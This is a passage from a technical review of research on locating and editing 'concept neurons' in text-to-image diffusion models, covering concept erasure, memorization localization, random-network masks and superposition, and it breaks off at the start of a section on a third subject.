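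Chavhan and colleagues report that the skilled neurons make up about 0.12% of the model's weights. This figure mostly reflects the 2% setting. The hidden lists are four times as long as the feature lists, so the second matrices of the 16 feed-forward networks hold

$$4 \times (5 \times 320^2 + 5 \times 640^2 + 6 \times 1280^2) \approx 49.6 \text{ million}$$

weights. Two percent of that is 991,000, or 0.115% of the U-Net. The union over steps adds some weights and the comparison with the reference prompts removes some, and the sets end up between 1% and 3% of the matrices searched. As with the one percent in Cones, the number says little about how many weights a concept needs.

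### What disappears, and what else goes with it

Chavhan and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, generated 500 images per class and had ResNet-50, an image classifier, identify them. Nguyen, Phan and Doan later repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024). The table gives the share of images that the classifier recognized, averaged over the ten erasures.

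| Model | Erased class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ConceptPrune, from Chavhan and colleagues | 1.8% | 80.4% |
| ConceptPrune, from Nguyen and colleagues | 13.3% | 66.0% |

Both tests found a large effect on the erased class, but their results differ on how much the other classes were damaged. Some of the original retention figures are hard to believe. In one case, Chavhan and colleagues report 98.6% for the preserved classes, but in the later test the unedited model scores at most about 86% on any nine of the ten classes, partly because it rarely draws a recognizable cassette player. However, Nguyen and colleagues had a competing method and had to guess one setting that the ConceptPrune paper leaves out. The true damage to other classes is therefore uncertain.

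The method also works on less concrete concepts. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, it reduced the number that produced nudity from 796 to 47. Pruning the neurons for "man" or "woman" reversed the apparent gender in 87% of pictures of people at work, although it sometimes removed the person.

Removing Van Gogh's skilled neurons left a cat without the style. Chavhan and colleagues also tried the opposite deletion, removing the weights that scored higher for the plain prompt, and the images kept the style but lost the cat. Together, these results are better evidence of separation than one deletion alone, because general damage would not explain why each deletion spares something different. However, the only evidence is example pictures.

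Erasing a concept can also remove related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed a few other breeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, measured a similar effect for artists. After ConceptPrune had erased Van Gogh's style, the styles of five other artists were missing from 39.2% of the pictures that should have shown them, up from 6.2% in the unedited model. For five everyday objects, the failure rate rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The deleted weights seem to contribute to painting styles more broadly, not just Van Gogh's.

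### Gone, or only harder to reach?

A model that fails to draw a parachute on request may still be able to draw one, so researchers search for inputs that make the concept return. Chavhan and colleagues found such prompts for parachutes in 34% of attempts and for churches in 22%. Nguyen and colleagues used similar attacks on their own ConceptPrune models and succeeded in 92% of attempts for parachutes and at least 76% for churches. Li and colleagues report average success rates between 6% and 74% across six concepts and five kinds of attack. Other erasure methods have much the same problem.

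Retraining can also restore a concept quickly. Li and colleagues added small trainable matrices to a model from which ConceptPrune had erased Van Gogh's style, and trained them for 100 steps on Van Gogh images. The style returned in more than 80% of pictures.

Researchers usually conclude that deletion blocks the normal route to the concept and leaves much of the knowledge in place. They are probably right, but these tests can overstate how much remains. Textual Inversion shows that an optimized input can supply information the weights lack, and retraining on Van Gogh images could teach the style again. A control would run the same attack, or the same 100 steps of retraining, for a style the model never learned. If the erased style came back much faster or more reliably, the difference would have to come from what the deletion left behind.

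### Weights that promote a concept and weights that suppress it

ConceptPrune looks only for weights that are active for a concept, whether or not their activity helps. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate whether deleting a weight would help or hurt. Let $J$ measure how well the model generates a concept. To first order, deleting weight $w_i$ lowers $J$ by

$$a_i = w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

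Component Attribution for Diffusion Model (CAD) needs only gradients to compute a score $a_i$ for each weight. Positive weights ($a_i > 0$) promote the concept, and negative weights ($a_i < 0$) suppress it.

They checked the estimate by deleting small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and it correlated well with the actual change in $J$. But CAD deletes the highest-scoring weights together, and the two-weight example for Cones showed that a first-order estimate can be badly wrong in that case, so the pictures are a better test.

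CAD-Erase deletes the most positive weights. For this purpose, $J$ is the squared difference between the noise that the model predicts with the word "parachute" and with an empty prompt. Deleting weights that contribute to this difference makes the model treat "parachute" more like no prompt at all. Nguyen and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the weights and compared several kinds of layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with these averages over ten classes:

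| Layers with deletions | Erased class recognized | Other classes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Deleting cross-attention weights removed less of the target and did far more damage to everything else. This counts against the idea that known concepts have separate neurons in cross-attention, where CNS searches. One likely reason is that every word of every prompt passes through the same key and value matrices. Deleting a smaller share of the cross-attention weights might still have worked better, since the best share may differ between kinds of layer.

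Even in feed-forward layers, the separation was incomplete. Recognition of other classes fell by seven points, and removing Rembrandt's style also affected Caravaggio's similar style. The approach carried over to newer models, where deleting at most 0.03% of the weights reduced nudity detections on the risky prompts by 87% in Stable Diffusion XL and by 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Deleting weights can also strengthen a concept

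CAD-Amplify instead deletes the most negative weights. Nguyen and colleagues set $J$ to minus the ordinary denoising loss on five photographs of an object, so removing a negative weight should lower the loss.

| Class | Recognized before | Recognized after | Other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% → 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% → 76.3% |
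| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% → 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% → 77.3% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% → 77.6% |

Some negative scores are to be expected, but it is more surprising that a change as crude as deleting those weights improves the pictures this much. The gain may partly reflect ResNet-50's biases, since the researchers chose photographs that it had already classified correctly and then used it to score the results. The gain also varied between models and between classes. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition of parachutes rose from 63% to 96%, but recognition of cassette players rose only from 16% to 19%.

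Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened negative weights instead of deleting them. Doubling the weights cut recognition of the target from 78% to 3.5%, as expected if these weights suppress the concept. Multiplying them by 1.5 had no visible effect, although under a linear account $J$ should change about half as much as when they are doubled. Recognition may have a sharp threshold, or the linear account may fail for changes this large.

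### A possible explanation of the Cones effect

CAD-Amplify offers a way to understand why deleting weights makes the user's cat appear in Cones. With $J = -L$, the attribution becomes

$$a_i = -w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

which is the Cones score with its sign reversed. At the starting point, the weights that Cones deletes therefore have strongly negative attributions. In CAD's terms, the cat's concept neurons suppress the cat.

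Neither group tested this interpretation. The losses also differ, because only Cones includes the prior-preserving term. Nguyen and colleagues say that Cones inserts new objects, while CAD-Amplify magnifies existing knowledge.

Suppression does not imply that the model already contained the user's cat. Some weights presumably make "V* cat" come out as a typical cat, with common fur and a common face. Deleting them could make the picture look more like the user's cat, whose fur and face are unusual. The weights would then hold information about typical cats, and the photographs would determine which parts of that information to remove.

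The same account makes amplifying harder to distinguish from implanting. CAD-Amplify also used five photographs to select what to delete, so the new cassette players may come partly from those photographs and partly from what the model had already learned. Comparing the generated cassette players with the photographs would help settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report doing so.

One could test this interpretation by running the Cones search on photographs of something the model already draws fairly well, such as a famous building. If the selected weights suppress the building, deleting them should improve the likeness and doubling them should make it worse.

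### CO-ALIGN measures what concepts share

*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, July 2026) uses concept neurons to study relations between concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to draw nurses as women, and the paper's method, CO-ALIGN, is meant to make "nurse" equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse" inside the model.

They define a concept neuron as a cross-attention weight whose change measurably alters the CLIP score between a generated picture and the concept. They select gradients whose absolute size is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because absolute size ignores the sign, the definition includes both weights that promote the concept and weights that suppress it.

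To compare concepts, CO-ALIGN averages the gradients within each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in an attention layer. It sets averages below the threshold to zero and keeps the rest as the concept's "fingerprint". Two concepts are close in the graph if their fingerprints have a high cosine similarity, averaged over the key, query and value matrices. With eight heads in each of the 16 cross-attention layers, a fingerprint has only 128 entries per type of matrix. If the averages followed a normal distribution, about three heads would pass the threshold. The graph therefore compares concepts much more coarsely than a comparison of single weights would, and two concepts can look close even if they use the same heads in different ways.

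CO-ALIGN then trains the text encoder, followed by the cross-attention weights, until the graph has the desired distances. Across four occupations, the measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.032. For two genders, those values correspond to splits of about 90 to 10 and 52 to 48. Imbalance by race and age also fell by more than 90%.

The results are useful for reducing bias but provide little evidence about whether a concept has its own neurons, because Mansi and colleagues train all the key, query and value weights in cross-attention, not just those above the threshold. They also cite Cones among the works that established that information about a concept is concentrated in a few weights, but the Cones experiments don't support a claim that strong.

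Their most relevant result suggests that concepts share weights. When they moved two concepts closer to nudity in the graph, four related concepts that they had not trained moved closer too, by 0.15 to 0.22 in similarity. If every concept had separate weights, we would not expect training one to move its neighbors.

### CeFlune treats a whole matrix as one neuron

Li and colleagues' method, CeFlune, uses a much larger "Unit Neuron", which is an entire linear module (a weight matrix with its bias) and can hold more than a million weights. They compare it to a voxel, the small block of brain tissue that fMRI measures. This comparison with fMRI is fairer than the one in Cones, because both a module and a voxel combine many smaller units.

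CeFlune looks at how each module responds over the whole generation. For a list of activations $h$, it uses a statistic that is approximately

$$\psi(h) \approx \frac{\sum_n |h_n|}{\sqrt{\sum_n h_n^2}}$$

as long as hardly any activations are zero. This measures how evenly the activity is spread rather than how strong it is. For four equal activations the ratio is 2, and if one is much larger than the others, it is close to 1. A module's response at a denoising step is the statistic for its output minus the statistic for its input.

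CeFlune records each module's responses at every step with the prompt "parachute", then with an empty prompt, and averages each series over 60 random seeds. It selects a module if the two series show no statistically significant rank correlation, meaning that the module's responses follow a different course when the prompt names a parachute. But a module that reacts to almost any text would also pass, because CeFlune compares "parachute" with an empty prompt and not with other concepts.

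This may explain why the selected sets overlap so much. Li and colleagues compared the sets for 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found overlaps of up to 0.71, including some between concepts from different categories. Two sets of six modules have an overlap of 0.71 when they share five, whereas two random sets of six would overlap by less than 0.02 on average. The sets for buildings overlapped with each other more consistently than those within other categories did.

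The selection is also sensitive to random noise. For the parachute, the set from a single seed had an average overlap of only 0.20 with the set from all 60 seeds. The overlap was 0.45 with 20 seeds and 0.83 with 50, and even the last figure is inflated because the 50 seeds are among the 60. Two different concepts can therefore share more modules than two estimates of the same concept made with different numbers of seeds.

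To erase a concept, CeFlune trains the selected modules for 600 steps and freezes the rest. For the parachute, it selected six modules with 11.17 million parameters, about 1% of the model. Li and colleagues ran controls that replaced the selection or the training, with averages over six concepts:

| Modules | Operation | Pictures without the concept | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
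| None (original model) | None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Selected | Training | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Random, same number | Training | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Random, similar number of parameters | Training | 74.5% | 25.16 |
| Selected | Set to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |

Selecting the modules beats choosing them at random by at least 22 points. But training random modules also removes the concept from most pictures, so much of the success comes from the training rather than the selection. Setting the selected modules to zero damages ordinary pictures more than training them does, and Li and colleagues argue against it because several concepts share the modules.

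Erasing the parachute, the paper's main example of efficient erasure, also did the most damage. The parachute disappeared from every picture, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58.

Li and colleagues also tested CeFlune on several newer generators. The concept was missing from 96.8% of pictures in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 93.2% in FLUX, but only 74.6% in Stable Diffusion XL. They also adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3. It removed the concept from 97.8% of pictures but reduced the CLIP score from 25.37 to 15.16, which suggests it had largely broken the model.

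### The methods side by side

The methods use the same word for weights and for whole matrices, and they select them for different reasons.

| Method | Kind of neuron | Layers | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | Single weight | Keys and values in attention | Set to zero | New subject appears |
| CNS | Single weight | Keys and values in cross-attention | Train | New subject appears |
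| ConceptPrune | Single weight | Second feed-forward matrix | Set to zero | Known concept mostly disappears, related ones suffer |
| CAD-Erase | Single weight, promoting | Mainly feed-forward | Set to zero | Known concept mostly disappears |
| CAD-Amplify | Single weight, suppressing | U-Net | Set to zero | Known concept appears more often |
| CO-ALIGN | Single weight, averaged by head for the graph | Cross-attention | Train all key, query and value weights, after the text encoder | Concepts move closer, bias falls |
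| CeFlune | Whole linear module | Any part of the denoising network | Train | Known concept mostly disappears |

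## Does a sufficient set show where a subject is stored?

Liu and colleagues found weights whose deletion makes Stable Diffusion draw the user's cat. This doesn't show that the model stores the cat in those weights, because other researchers have used the same kind of deletion to give networks abilities they were never trained to have.

### Four claims about one set of weights

Calling a set of weights the cat's concept neurons could mean any of four things:

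- The set is sufficient: changing these weights alone makes the model draw the cat.
- It is necessary: all of these weights have to change, and restoring some of them spoils the likeness.
- It is unique: no other set would work as well.
- It is specific: the set serves this cat and no other subject.

A single output channel can show how a sufficient set may differ from the set of weights that stores a subject. Suppose four weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 feed the channel, every text feature equals 1, and generating the cat requires a channel value of 0.6. The channel's value is then 0.9.

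| Weights set to zero | Value of the channel |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| First | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 |
| Third and fourth | 0.6 |

Each of the three deletions is sufficient, and each stops being sufficient if any of its weights is kept. But the three sets have no weights in common, and they are not specific to the subject, because any of them would also work for a wooden pot that needed 0.6. It would also be odd to say that a deleted weight stores the 0.6, since 0.6 is the sum of the weights that remain.

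*Cones* tests sufficiency but not necessity, since Liu and colleagues never restore part of a set to see whether the cat still appears. Their results count against uniqueness, at least for the cat and the pot together, because two masks that worked about equally well for that pair shared only 53.27% of their neurons. *Cones 2* is stronger evidence against uniqueness, because it draws single subjects about as well as *Cones* without changing any weight in the image network.

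The evidence reported for specificity is that two subjects' sets overlap little in one layer. This shows that the search selected mostly different weights for the two subjects there, but not whether one cat's set would also work for another cat.

### Was the cat there to be found?

Liu and colleagues hope to show more than sufficiency. They ask whether neurons in a pretrained model are already tuned to particular concepts, as brain cells are, and conclude that a small cluster of neurons "dominate the generation of this subject."

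One version of this claim is sensible. If concept neurons suppress the subject, as the comparison with CAD-Amplify suggested, then finding them would reveal something about how the pretrained model controls the appearance of the cats it generates, even if its training data did not include this particular cat.

But that is a claim about control, not storage. The user's cat was presumably not in the training data, so the mask may create it from the model's general abilities, using information from the photographs.

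The subjects in the experiments are a slightly less clear case than a private pet. Liu and colleagues downloaded their images from e-commerce sites and Unsplash, a public photo library, so Stable Diffusion may have been trained on some of them. New photographs of a handmade object would rule this out. If Cones worked just as well on that object, finding a mask could not depend on the model having stored the subject beforehand.

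### A mask can add what a network never learned

Masking some of an image classifier's weights can adapt it to new tasks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze the weights of VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They then taught it new tasks, such as telling 200 species of birds apart, by learning which weights to set to zero.

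Piggyback's training works much like the search in Cones and adjusts each mask value using the same product of weight and slope. It keeps a real number for each mask value, starting at 0.01, and deletes the weight while that number is below 0.005. Unlike Cones, which deletes its weights only once, after the search, Piggyback applies these deletions at every training step, so the loss reflects them and later steps can undo a bad one.

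Mallya and colleagues compared the masks with two alternatives. One kept all the original weights and trained only a new final layer, and the other fine-tuned a separate network for each task. Piggyback also trains a new final layer, so the first comparison isolates what the mask adds.

| Task | Error, new final layer only | Error, mask | Error, separate network | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
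| Flowers | 20.01% | 7.19% | 7.35% | 4.51% |
| Birds | 36.49% | 20.99% | 21.30% | 14.09% |
| Cars | 54.66% | 11.87% | 12.49% | 17.03% |
| Sketches | 58.53% | 22.70% | 23.54% | 27.23% |
| Painters | 49.53% | 29.91% | 29.84% | 34.14% |

Masks did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on VGG-16, but the gap was larger on newer designs. On ResNet-50, for example, masks had an error rate of 28.67% on the painter task, compared with 24.40% for fine-tuning.

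The last column suggests another explanation for the small sets in Cones. Flowers, which the original features already handled fairly well, needed the fewest deletions, and the harder tasks needed more. The number of deleted weights seems to reflect how much the network had to change, although it also depends on the threshold. If the same is true in Cones, a cat's set is small because Stable Diffusion already draws cats well, and the set's size is weak evidence of how much of the network stores the cat.

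*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) showed that masks can do more than uncover what a network has already learned about birds and flowers from ImageNet. The method keeps a network's random weights fixed and trains only the choice of which ones to use. Each weight has a score, and the network uses the highest-scoring 30% of weights in every layer. Training adjusts the scores with the same product of weight and slope, so a weight that dropped out can return.

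The best of these networks classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. It used 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a large network called Wide ResNet-50. A smaller network with 21.8 million ordinarily trained weights got the same score, and the full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% after ordinary training. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would get 0.1%.

The random network had not been trained on any photographs before the mask search began, so it can't have stored what a goldfish looks like. Yet keeping a selected subset of its weights was sufficient to make it recognize goldfish.

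The result extends beyond classifiers. Yeo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Find Strong Lottery Tickets in Generative Models?*, found image generators inside untrained networks, in some cases keeping only 10% of the weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation with a transformer. With pretrained word embeddings, their masked networks performed 98% and 92% as well as trained ones on two benchmarks.

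### Where the new information comes from

A few fixed weights can form many different filters if each can be switched off. For example, the weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 allow $2^4 = 16$ filters. If Cones deletes 1.32% of the 19.2 million cross-attention weights, there are about $2^{1{,}940{,}000}$ possible masks, a number with more than 580,000 digits.

Ramanujan and colleagues use this abundance to explain why good subnetworks exist. Suppose a subnetwork has a tiny chance $q$ of performing well, and there are $S$ subnetworks. Treating them as independent, the chance that all of them fail is

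$$(1-q)^S.$$

With $q$ at one in a million and $S$ at ten million, that is already below 0.005%, and $S$ grows very quickly with the width of the network. The subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent, but the argument gives the right intuition. It also fits their finding, on a smaller dataset, that masks work best when they keep between 30% and 70% of the weights, since the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept.

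Even when a good mask exists, finding it takes training data. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes up to 7.6 megabytes, and training on ImageNet photographs determines those bits. In Cones, a thousand training steps on the user's photographs determine the mask.

Stable Diffusion is already trained, and Cones deletes a far smaller share of weights than these methods do, so Cones's masks must rely heavily on what the model has already learned. When Mallya and colleagues put masks on a ResNet-50, the error on birds was 18.41% with ImageNet weights and 66.24% with random weights. A mask for the cat therefore probably combines the model's general knowledge of cats with new information about this one. We can't tell how much came from each just by seeing that the mask produces the cat.

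### Does the choice of weights count for something?

A defender of concept neurons could reply that the selected weights must reflect something about the subject. Two masks for the same pair of subjects overlap much more than chance would predict, and Liao and colleagues get better results from training the selected weights than from training random ones.

Agreement between mask searches and better results than random masks are informative, but they don't necessarily show where a subject is stored. A mask search finds weights that are useful to change, given the photographs and the current state of the model. Two searches that start from the same model and photographs have similar gradients to follow, so they should agree. Learned masks also do much better than arbitrary ones in random networks, where an arbitrary mask would produce another random network. A mask can therefore beat a random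 choice even when nothing is stored.

Researchers who study language models face the same problem. They often look for the part of a network that holds a fact or behavior, edit that part, and take a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not by itself show that the chosen part was necessary or the best place to edit.

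Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best edit at each location, so that a location wouldn't look bad just because the edit was poor. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behavior.

This is one example from language models, and the random-weight control in CNS suggests the opposite for images. But Liao and colleagues trained both sets with the same settings, which may have suited the selected weights better. Comparing the locations themselves would require tuning the learning rate and number of steps separately for each set.

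### Tracing a memorized photograph to a few units

Stable Diffusion has certainly stored some of its training images, in whole or in part. For certain captions from its training data, version 1.4 reproduces the training image almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. Researchers call this verbatim memorization. In template memorization, the model repeats only part of an image, such as its layout. Looking for where these images are stored avoids the main difficulty with the user's cat, which is that there may be nothing to find.

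Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the cross-attention value layers for the units responsible. Switching off one of these units is equivalent to zeroing all 768 weights that feed it. Their method, NeMo, works in three stages:

1. It measures memorization after a single denoising step. For a memorized caption, the model's first prediction changes the image in much the same way from any starting noise, so high similarity between different starts is a sign of memorization.
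2. It switches off units whose activations are unusually high or low for the caption, then includes less unusual ones until the similarity falls to a normal level.
3. It switches units back on, first by layer and then one at a time. If the memorization stays away, it drops them from the set.

The third stage is the kind of restoration test that Cones lacks. It reduced the median set for a verbatim image from 26.5 units to four, or 3,072 weights. That is about 1% of the number of weights in a typical Cones set, if Cones searched only cross-attention.

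Switching those units off reduced the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers left it at 0.80. The match between picture and caption hardly changed. For 28 captions, a single unit was enough, and five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of the verbatim images. Template memorization was more spread out, with a median of 21 units and at least 50 for about a third of the captions.

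However, the units are not specific to one image. Two units in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers.

Hintersdorf and colleagues think these units trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Switching off units in the convolutional layers didn't stop the copying, which suggests that no small group of units there is solely responsible for it. NeMo is good evidence that a few units are needed for a particular caption to bring up its image, but the model doesn't necessarily store the image in those units.

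### The photograph comes back

A year later, all five NeMo researchers worked with Antoni Kowalczuk on *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which challenged the idea that memorization is local. They switched off the units NeMo had found, then looked for another input that would still produce the memorized image. To find one, they adjusted the text embedding by gradient descent for 50 steps, without requiring it to match actual words. They also tested a pruning method by Chavhan and colleagues that deletes feed-forward weights, much as ConceptPrune does.

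The table shows the share of images that the model copied closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With the original caption | With the optimized embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, after feed-forward pruning | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

An optimized embedding can itself add information about an image, as a mask can, so the last row is essential. With more than 500 optimization steps, the method could reproduce an arbitrary image. With 50 steps, it raised the similarity between generated images and non-memorized originals from 0.17 to 0.48, which is too low to count as copying. For memorized images, similarity reached 0.91 after NeMo. Most of that difference must come from something the pruned model still contained. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

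Kowalczuk and colleagues then tested locality more directly by starting from 100 random embeddings for one memorized image. All 100 led to embeddings that reproduced the image, and these embeddings remained scattered. The activations they caused differed from one another about as much as those for captions of 100 different images.

The second result is not very surprising for the value layers, because a value is the text embedding multiplied by a matrix. Scattered embeddings will therefore usually give scattered values, wherever the model stores the image. The comparison is more informative deeper in the network, where Kowalczuk and colleagues report similar results, although they measured only the first denoising step.

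Their comparison of selected weights is the most directly relevant to Cones. They ran each localization method on different embeddings that produced the same image. With feed-forward pruning, the overlap between the selected sets stayed below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first value layer, where NeMo finds most of its units. Two small random sets would overlap far less. But the sets selected for different memorized images overlapped about as much, so most of the agreement was not specific to the image.

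Agreement above chance between repeated searches for one subject may not show where that subject is stored. It needs to be compared with the agreement between different subjects, as well as with random sets. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated searches for one cat, so we can't tell whether the overlap between their cat and pot is lower than the overlap between two searches for the same cat.

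Kowalczuk and colleagues could remove the images by training the whole network against the optimized embeddings, which reduced copying under renewed attack to 2%. Training small added matrices didn't work. Pruning ten times as many feed-forward weights worked but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

These results show that NeMo had not removed the images. They don't rule out that a small set of weights holds an image, because a better search might find one. The two papers are also more compatible than their titles suggest, since generating an image from its caption can depend on a few units even if the rest of the network can produce the same image in other ways.

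### From copied photographs to a user's cat

A memorized photograph should be easy to locate in a model, because the model learned it in training, reproduces it almost exactly, and associates it with a fixed caption. To generate a personalized subject, such as a particular cat, the model has to draw it in new poses and places, which probably uses more of its general knowledge. Template memorization is a closer comparison, and it involved more units than exact memorization. If researchers can't locate a copied photograph, a few hundred thousand deleted weights are unlikely to contain everything the model stores about a cat.

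The comparison is limited because NeMo removes something the model learned in training, while Cones adds something afterward. In Cones, the original and masked models differ only in the deleted weights, so the location of the change is known exactly. But those weights are zero when the model generates the cat, so the model relies on all the other weights to produce the image. Knowing where the change was made therefore doesn't locate everything the model needs to generate the cat.

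Optimized embeddings could also help check whether the untouched model already contained the cat. The test would compare how many steps it takes to find an embedding that produces the user's cat, a famous building, and an object made after the model's training. If the cat took about as many steps as the new object, the untouched model probably had no stored cat for the mask search to find. Textual Inversion shows that an embedding can produce a new subject, but the 5,000 steps Liu and colleagues trained it for aren't comparable with the 50 steps used for memorized images, because Textual Inversion adjusts only one word's vector.

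## Are subjects better described as directions in superposition?

Stable Diffusion may have no dedicated place in its weights for the user's cat, but it must still represent the cat while generating an image of it. Many interpretability researchers would look for the cat as a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern of values across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. A cat and a wooden pot could then use all the same weights without interfering with each other. If so, being able to combine two subjects is not evidence that they have separate neurons.

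### Features, directions and units

A layer with $m$ units produces $m$ activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in this space. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are

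$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2.$$

A feature whose direction lies along an axis has its own unit. Any other feature is spread over several units, and each of those units may respond to several unrelated features.

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions if some confusion between them is acceptable. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they call the confusion interference.

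The smallest case of superposition has two features and one unit. Suppose the first feature raises the unit's value and the second lowers it, so that $W = (1, -1)$. If the first feature has strength 0.7 and the second is absent, the unit's value is 0.7. Multiplying by $W$ again gives (0.7, −0.7), and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into the correct answer, (0.7, 0). But if both features have strength 0.7, they cancel and the network loses both. This is worthwhile only if the two features rarely occur together.

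Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on artificial data with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

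$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance because it can remove negative interference at no cost when only one feature is present.

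Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy models to real networks. Even in toy models, the amount of superposition depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) changed it by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

### A spread-out code may have no superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Suppose a network has to represent the 16 combinations of four colors and four shapes with units that are either on or off.

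- It could give each colored shape its own unit, which takes 16 units.
- It could use one unit per color and one per shape, so that a green square turns on two of eight units. Olah calls this composition.
- It could give each colored shape one of the 16 on-off patterns of just four units. This is superposition at its maximum.

The last two codes both spread an object over several units. A later layer can easily pick out everything green from the compositional code, but it generally can't do this in a single linear step when four units encode objects as arbitrary patterns. The arbitrary patterns would also become ambiguous if two objects were shown at once.

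A code can also be spread out simply by rotating it. If two features lie along two axes, rotating the space spreads each feature over both units without creating any interference. Elhage and colleagues give a formal test for superposition, in which the feature directions are the columns of a matrix $W$. The features are in superposition if $W^\top W$ has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

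A user's cat may be more naturally described as a composition of existing features. Stable Diffusion already represents tabby fur, white paws and green eyes, and a particular cat could be an unusual combination of features like these. The cat would then need no neuron of its own and no new direction, although adding the existing directions together would still give a direction for the cat.

The work above concerns activations, whereas Cones makes a claim about weights. Weights map one direction to another. A value matrix, for example, maps a direction in the text features to one in the image features, so a single weight can serve many features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives this as one reason networks are hard to interpret directly from their weights. To compare the two accounts, we have to work out what a subject stored as a direction would look like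 in a weight matrix.

### Two subjects that share every weight

In a small example, a value matrix has two text features and two output channels. Subject A's identifier has the text vector $c_A = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and requires a value change of $v_A = (1,\ 1)$. Subject B's identifier has the text vector $c_B = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and requires a value change of $v_B = (1,\ -1)$. Both text vectors have length 1.

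The simplest weight change for one subject is the outer product of its text vector and its output, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other:

$$\Delta_A = c_A^\top v_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_B = c_B^\top v_B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their sum is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.4 \\ 1.4 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

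For subject A, the first channel changes by $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 1.4 = 1$ and the second by $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 1$. The same calculation for B gives 1 and −1. These are exactly the changes required for each subject, even though both subjects use all four weights and so overlap by 100%.

The sum works because the text vectors are perpendicular ($c_A \cdot c_B = -0.48 + 0.48 = 0$), so subject B's change has no effect on A's token. In the earlier example of joining masks, by contrast, the two sets shared no weights, but joining them still spoiled both subjects. Subjects can combine by addition whether or not they have separate neurons, so successful combination doesn't favor either account.

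The two subjects in this example are not in superposition, since two directions fit into two dimensions. If we rotate the text axes so that A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1), the same change becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and now A has the first row to itself and B has the second. Whether a subject has weights of its own can depend on the choice of axes.

### A third subject doesn't fit

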